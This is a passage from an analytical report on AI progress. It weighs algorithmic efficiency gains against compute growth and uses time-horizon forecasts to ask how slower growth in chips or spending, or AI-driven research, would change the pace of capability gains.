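Progress in methods therefore depended partly on growing compute. If training runs had stayed small, developers would have gained much less from the same inventions. The team estimates a gain of only about 20-fold in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute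 grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Forecasters who treat past efficiency gains as a separate source of growth may therefore count some of the effect of compute twice. The advantage of a Transformer over an LSTM grows with the size of the training run, but a developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing extra from that. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and by 0% when compared with ordinary Transformers. Only new inventions would help a developer whose compute had stopped growing. Researchers may also need large training runs to find them, because a method that works best at scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

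The 88% figure rests on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute of a notable model in 2023, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper heroic. The result is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across this range. The exact share is doubtful, but the experiments clearly show the growing advantage of Transformers. The share might even be too low, because the calculation fixes the benefit of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, at a factor of two. Forethought cites two later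 studies in which that benefit is larger and grows with compute.

### The contribution of data

These experiments all used the same training text, so they could not measure progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, collected a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

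As with the Transformer components, the two gains overlapped. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold gain in efficiency, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data, a gain of 1.57× a year. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by choosing from a fixed stock. Still, better data makes a model more capable without a faster chip, so this part of progress depends less on hardware than the part that comes from scale-dependent designs.

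### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

Several statistical studies find much faster progress than these experiments. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two before models approach full marks, so they placed all the models and benchmarks on one scale:

**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

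where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The method links models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

To separate method from compute, they assumed that

**capability = k × ln C + b**

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

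e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. On the same scale, training compute growing at 5× a year adds 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27. Compute and method thus contributed about equally, and together they come to 0.57 a year, close to the observed rise of 0.55 in frontier capability.

The even split depends heavily on k. With k from Llama 2 (0.20), compute accounts for about 55% of the progress and the yearly efficiency gain is 4×. With k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), compute accounts for a third and the gain is 20×. When Ho, Denain and colleagues also allow for statistical error, the gain ranges from 1× to 50×. They also assume that a better method helps equally at every scale. If much of the gain came from designs whose benefit grows with compute, they attribute some of the effect of compute to better algorithms.

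| Study | Progress measured | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2023 to early 2025 | about 3.5× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's guess, including later training stages | 10× (2× to 50×) |

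The third figure averages the 7.5-fold gain over the 1.6 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. This average is unreliable because, in the regression, all of the gain occurs between the first and second periods.

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that were the trend, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research that speeds itself up, and existing estimates vary more for the rate of efficiency improvement than for any other input to the model.

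Simple comparisons still suggest that better methods contributed substantially. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, although both used about the same training compute, which suggests efficiency gains of 2× to 5× a year. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept rising over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew.

### The effect of reasoning models

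Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds with the Rosetta Stone method, has risen by 14 points a year. The top score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

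The scores of individual models show how much the training method mattered. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model. V3 scores 133 and R1 almost 140, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the older rate. GPT-4.5, the model with by far the most compute in the "secret sauce" study, scores 138, while OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scores 143.

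Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trends by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, progress had clearly sped up, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. After an initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The exception was a test in which models have only five attempts to write working code and cannot use other tools. The three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other tasks may have sped up less.

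Ho, Denain and colleagues date the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. But their test gave a false positive in 38% of simulated histories without an acceleration, so the exact date means little.

### Whether reasoning saves compute or spends it

A rise from 6 to 14 points a year could mean that developers found a more efficient method or a new way to use compute. Reasoning models did save training compute, and Epoch AI puts the gain from early ones at about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. Their new training stage was also cheap at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

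Reasoning models use far more inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to separate two effects of reinforcement learning. It made answers somewhat better at a given length, and it let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. In Ord's example, the longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement.

A rough calculation shows when the trade saves compute overall. Suppose that a reasoning model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, performs as well as an ordinary model trained with 10²⁷. The ordinary model would have about 316 billion parameters if size grows with the square root of compute. At two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from the larger model takes 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a 30,000-token answer from the reasoning model takes 6 × 10¹⁵. The training saving of 9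 × 10²⁶ FLOP is used up after

9 × 10²⁶ / (5.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 170 billion answers

A model for a research laboratory might never give 170 billion answers, but a billion users would reach that total after 170 answers each. So reasoning probably increases total compute for a popular product. Demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a listing of its research.

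Further gains from reinforcement learning also need rapidly growing amounts of compute. Ord estimates that matching the effect of 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford such increases when reinforcement learning used very little compute, but that stage cannot last long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in reply that this ratio is based on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. This weakens the claim that reasoning will stay expensive, but a developer who wants the best possible result can still keep improving it by using more inference compute.

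Newer experiments describe the returns more precisely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, before performance levels off,

**performance = R₀ + B × log(C / C₀)**

where C is now the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the performance at a reference amount C₀, and B is the gain per unit of log compute. As in ordinary training, each equal step needs an equal multiple of compute. In mathematics the formula predicted results reliably at up to twice the compute used to fit it, and predictions for coding and planning were less accurate. That is a very short range for a technique that developers have been scaling up by factors of ten.

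Reinforcement learning builds on earlier training rather than replacing it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that had a lower loss before reinforcement learning consistently performed better after it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grows as a power of the compute available for reinforcement learning, so a developer who uses more compute for this stage should also use a larger model.

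Some evidence suggests that inference is also becoming more compute-efficient. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) divides each model's accuracy by the logarithm of the operations it uses, and finds that newer open models score higher. But this measure hardly penalises heavy use of compute. At the same accuracy, going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations lowers the score by only 7%, so higher accuracy may account for much of the improvement.

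Reasoning was an improvement in method, and it made extra compute useful in two more stages, reinforcement learning and answering. The jump from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 is mostly evidence of better methods. The fast rise since then reflects both better methods and much greater spending, and Epoch AI's index cannot separate the two because it does not adjust for the compute behind each score.

### What this implies for chip density

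These studies count operations, regardless of whether the chip was old or new. None of them measures transistor density or the price of computing, so they can help estimate the importance of density only when combined with the hardware data.

Earlier estimates put transistor density's direct share of the growth in training compute at about 8–14%. If compute supplied half of the progress in capability, as the central Rosetta Stone estimate implies, density directly supplied about 4–7% of that progress. If the improvements in methods came entirely from larger training runs, density's share of the progress would be the full 8–14%. Both ranges are small, but they leave out density's indirect effects and cover only training. Reasoning models have moved more computation to inference, where memory bandwidth often matters more than the number of operations.

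The studies are weakest on what would happen if computing power stopped growing. All the released models they cover come from a period when it grew several-fold a year. Researchers could count on larger training runs, so they had less reason to look for methods that work without them. The progress they made therefore can't show how quickly they would improve AI with a fixed supply of chips.

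## Forecasts of AI progress if computing power grows more slowly

People have forecast AI progress from trends in computing power for decades. Early forecasts relied almost entirely on Moore's law. Newer ones treat spending and better methods as separate inputs, so they can estimate what would happen if one slowed down.

### Forecasts based on the brain's computing power

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which estimated the brain's speed from the eye. The retina picks out edges and movement, and Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing tissue, so it should need roughly

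1 billion × 75,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. In 2023, $1,000 would have paid for a thirtieth of an H100, or about 3 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second. The hardware forecast was roughly right, although an instruction is not quite the same as a 16-bit operation.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was more optimistic about hardware. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2020. At the H100's price, $1,000 still bought only about 1/300 of that in 2023. At a growth rate of 1.49× a year, closing the gap would take another 14 years. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 has held up better. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.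 In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, although Kurzweil's own bet on the question requires much longer ones. AI gained this ability earlier than Kurzweil forecast even though hardware improved more slowly, so the brain's speed was a poor guide to when AI would reach a given level.

Both forecasts compared the brain's speed with that of a computer running a finished program, but did not estimate the computing needed to produce that program. A machine doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would take over 30,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

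Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra assumed that the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and considered several ways to get from that speed to a training requirement. The lowest estimate was the computing a brain does while growing up (about 10²⁴ FLOP), and the highest was all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

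Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. This almost exactly matches the trend that Epoch AI measured for 32-bit arithmetic up to 2021, though prices have fallen somewhat faster since 2023. The larger error was the assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, which gives about a fivefold gain between 2020 and 2026. At 3× a year, the gain over that period is more than 700-fold, and even the lowest estimate in the previous section, 1.57× a year, gives 15-fold. The forecast was about right on hardware prices but still went wrong because so much of the progress came from other sources.

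### Time horizons

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do instead of comparing computers with brains. Their usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025.

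Forecasts from this trend have tended to be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra considered this much too conservative, because METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The January forecast looks better now than it did in March, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

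### From compute growth to time horizons

A straight-line extrapolation of time horizons cannot show what happens if compute grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that can. They start from effective compute:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

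The second equation says where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, so A improves faster when experimental compute, E, is larger:

**improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles only when the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. This gives

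**growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E**

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so growth of 4× a year is a rate of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In an economy of ideas like this one, developers need ever more experiments to keep improving algorithms at the same pace. If they stop increasing the compute they use for experiments, algorithmic progress also slows.

Whitfill and colleagues then use two facts about the years before 2026. Time horizons grew at a constant rate, and so did the compute that OpenAI spent on training and experiments. Within the model, both can be true only if F is a power law, which means that time horizon ∝ (A × C)^γ for some constant γ. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, the result is

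**growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute**

Everything before the last term is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Their estimate of γ is 0.454, and an earlier study of OpenAI estimated λ/β at about 0.95. If compute grows by 4× a year, the time horizon grows at a rate of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × ln 4 ≈ 1.23 per year, doubling every 6.8 months. The agreement with METR's figure of seven months is encouraging but partly luck, because both inputs are very uncertain.

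Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the second equation, since OpenAI's staff had been growing by 1.6× a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, among AI models trained with the same methods, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes small and large models built in the same way. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

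One slope fitted both model families well, accounting for 91% of the variation in 30 data points that span about four orders of magnitude of compute. This rose to 95% after a correction for Llama's larger models, which had too little training data for their size. With γ at 0.454, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same. The same figures imply that algorithms improved by about 3.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 37×).

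This is reasonable evidence for the first equation, but it doesn't test the second, because the methods within each family never changed. The claim that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute rests on theory and on the historical match between two smooth curves. Many other inputs, including the number of researchers, also grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025 and would have matched about as well. To separate their effects, we would need a period in which compute growth slowed but growth in the other inputs did not.

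### The projected delays

To estimate the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information, and extended the final year's growth rate beyond 2030. In this scenario, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

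Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. AI that can complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability would arrive only about two years late. But there are also hints in the data that extra compute helps less as models get larger. When Whitfill and colleagues account for this, that delay rises to seven years.

A simpler case shows what chip progress alone could do. Suppose that spending stops growing, so that compute increases only as fast as each dollar buys more of it. By the proportional rule,

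**new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) / ln(new compute growth)**

If a seven-month doubling went with compute growth of 4× a year, and computing per dollar improves by 1.49× a year, the new doubling time is

7 × ln 4 / ln 1.49 = 7 × 1.386 / 0.399 ≈ 24 months

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of chip improvement and for a starting doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's newest estimate. The last column shows how long the best public models would take to get from 27 hours to about 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

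| Growth in compute | Doubling time, if 7 months before | Doubling time, if 3.6 months before | Time from 27 hours to one month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year, no slowdown | 7 months | 3.6 months | 9 to 18 months |
| 1.49× a year, as chips have improved since 2023 | 24 months | 12.5 months | 2.7 to 5.3 years |
| 1.3× a year | 37 months | 19 months | 4 to 8 years |
| 1.1× a year, from cheaper transistors alone | 8.5 years | 4.4 years | 11 to 22 years |

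With flat spending, price-performance therefore makes an enormous difference, and the case for caring about chip density is strongest here. The slowdown would be more gradual than the table suggests, because companies would keep adding new chips to old ones for several years. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.3× a year, nearly the same rate as its time horizon, and using that figure for the old rate of compute growth shortens the 24 months to 21.

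Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper even if progress at the frontier slowed. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about 10× a year, with hardware contributing 1.5×, investment 2.5× and algorithms 3×. They calculate that without growth in investment, the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Hardware contributes less to this fall than algorithms do, so if chips stopped improving but algorithms kept gaining 3× a year, the same work would still drop to about $17,000 after ten years. However, algorithmic progress may also slow once training runs stop growing.

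### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than the model can explain. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. By the proportional rule, going from seven months to 3.6 would require compute growth to rise from 4× a year to

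4^(7/3.6) ≈ 15× a year

Nothing like that has happened. Training compute, developers' spending and the supply of AI chips have all grown far more slowly than that.

The constant in the model has therefore changed, and the dates it forecast are already outdated. Whitfill and colleagues expected models to be able to do one-month tasks in 2029 if compute kept growing at the old rate. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, public models would reach that level in autumn 2027.

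Measurement problems probably do not explain the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed this range by early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. If anything, then, the small rise in difficulty sped up the earlier growth in time horizons, which makes the later acceleration more impressive.

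The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, an error that large would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months. The doubling time could also change if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

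A more serious concern is that the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons. But real projects are also messier than test tasks and often have no answer that a computer can check. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics.

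The gap also makes compute growth more important. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI's progress on real work followed METR's trend but lagged it by that factor, AI would need another year and a half to make up the difference at 3.6 months per doubling, but more than five years at 12.5 months.

One explanation for the faster growth is reinforcement learning. The post *METR Time Horizons* found growth of about 10× a year in METR's data from early 2026. It predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still 10× a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. Another explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research themselves. If so, progress may depend less on compute than it does in the model.

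### AI doing AI research

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that AI research could speed itself up without more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that something like this is likely. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as people do, total effort should grow at closer to AI's rate.

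However, some of AI's growth comes from hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows 4.5× a year and that better algorithms add a gain of 3×. They also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic of a further 3× from improvements made after the main training. Together these multiply to 40.5× a year, and compute accounts for about 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 4.5 / ln 40.5). On fixed hardware, AI's research effort could grow only through the other 59%, and some of the post-training improvements also depend on using more inference compute.

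There is now some direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3× to 3×), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

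Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The published trend also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that without them, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

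In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop can accelerate on fixed hardware only if the combined effect of these steps is strong enough. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful labour.

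The version of the compute model that includes researchers gives an idea of how strong the loop has to be. It gives labour about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute one third. If all compute is fixed,

**growth rate of time horizon = 0.454 × 0.95 × 0.67 × growth rate of labour ≈ 0.29 × growth rate of labour**

If research labour grew only as fast as OpenAI's staff, the time horizon would double about every five years. Keeping the old seven-month doubling time would require research labour to grow roughly 60-fold every year. For AI to sustain that pace by supplying the labour itself, each doubling of the time horizon would have to multiply research labour by about 11. No human workforce could grow that fast, but AI labour might for a while if a slightly better model could take over whole categories of work from people.

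The formula overstates what labour can contribute, though, because it lets extra researchers make up for missing chips without limit. In practice, a thousand AI researchers who share a fixed set of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists who expect strong bottlenecks think that whichever input grows more slowly limits the rate of progress. Davidson argues that recent events count against the strongest form of this view, because labour sped up, compute growth did not, and progress still roughly doubled. A bottleneck could still appear once AI has used up the improvements that need few experiments. If the advantages of many of the best algorithms only appear at large scale, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggests, researchers on fixed hardware might not find them. Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but "still could go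 either way".

### How efficiently AI uses experiments

AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*. They created eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The AI system being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate AI programmer, the same in every run, wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

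At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the better or best attempt as the standard. Their main measure is

**compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs**

to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as hiring the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before then.

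In the compute model, gains from choosing better experiments work like extra experimental compute. If these gains double every three months, they have the same effect as increasing experimental compute 16-fold each year, but on the same chips. If compute is the only input to algorithmic research and training compute stays fixed, the time horizon would grow at a rate of about 1.2 per year (0.454 × 0.95 × ln 16), doubling about every seven months. Choosing better experiments could then replace all the compute growth behind the trend from 2019 to 2025. If experimental compute has only a third of the weight, the doubling time would be 21 months, about the same as in the flat-spending case with improving chips.

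Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores from the same tests, however, regardless of how much computing each attempt had used. These scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration in December 2025. The compute multiplier rises when a model reaches the expert's result faster, but not when it goes further. New models have become much faster at reaching a good human result, while how far they can surpass it with a fixed amount of computing has grown steadily. The final score may be the better guide to progress at the frontier, where there is no human result to catch up with.

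The tasks were also chosen to give quick, checkable results, and 40 hours on a single chip is far less computing power than frontier developers use in their experiments. To show what could follow if the trend does carry over, Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which AI research can speed itself up. The probability that better research judgement alone would set off an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, which is fair because it extends less than a year of fast growth several years ahead.

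### A slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* makes the most detailed case that progress will slow. It argues that spending cannot keep growing so fast beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that developers will run out of natural text to train on at about the same time. It also argues that reasoning training, which has kept progress going, may mostly bring out abilities that the model already had from its earlier training. If all three arguments are right and the models of 2030 are still not able to do research on their own, the next comparable advance could take decades.

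Some readers thought the essay was too optimistic about chips. Nesov assumes that computing per dollar will keep improving at about 1.4× a year, but chipmakers fund research from sales. If spending on AI chips stops growing, research budgets may stop growing too, and chips may improve more slowly. Nesov replied that price-performance has kept to its trend for decades, even though nobody could say in advance what would sustain it, that the heavy investment of the 2020s has yet to produce all its results, and that phone makers would keep paying for better transistors. The readers' worry seems stronger, because many of the recent gains came from shorter number formats and other one-time changes. The lower rows of the table show how much the rate of chip improvement matters.

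Events since the essay have weakened other parts of the argument. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so the commercial success that Nesov treats as uncertain looks more likely. The claim that reasoning training only brings out abilities a model already has also looks less plausible. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including a proof that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. No training text contained that proof. But computers can check results in mathematics, so such successes are weak evidence of how AI systems will do at work without clear answers.

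The funding argument is still sound, and Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow compute growth even when money is available. AI's capabilities by then matter most. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2028, they will reach about 3,300 hours, or 20 months of full-time work. If they double every seven months, they will reach about 320 hours, or two months. At the faster rate, AI might do most AI research before the slowdown starts, and the outcome would depend on how far that research can go with a fixed supply of chips. At the slower rate, people would still do much of the work, and slower growth in computing power would probably delay further progress by years.
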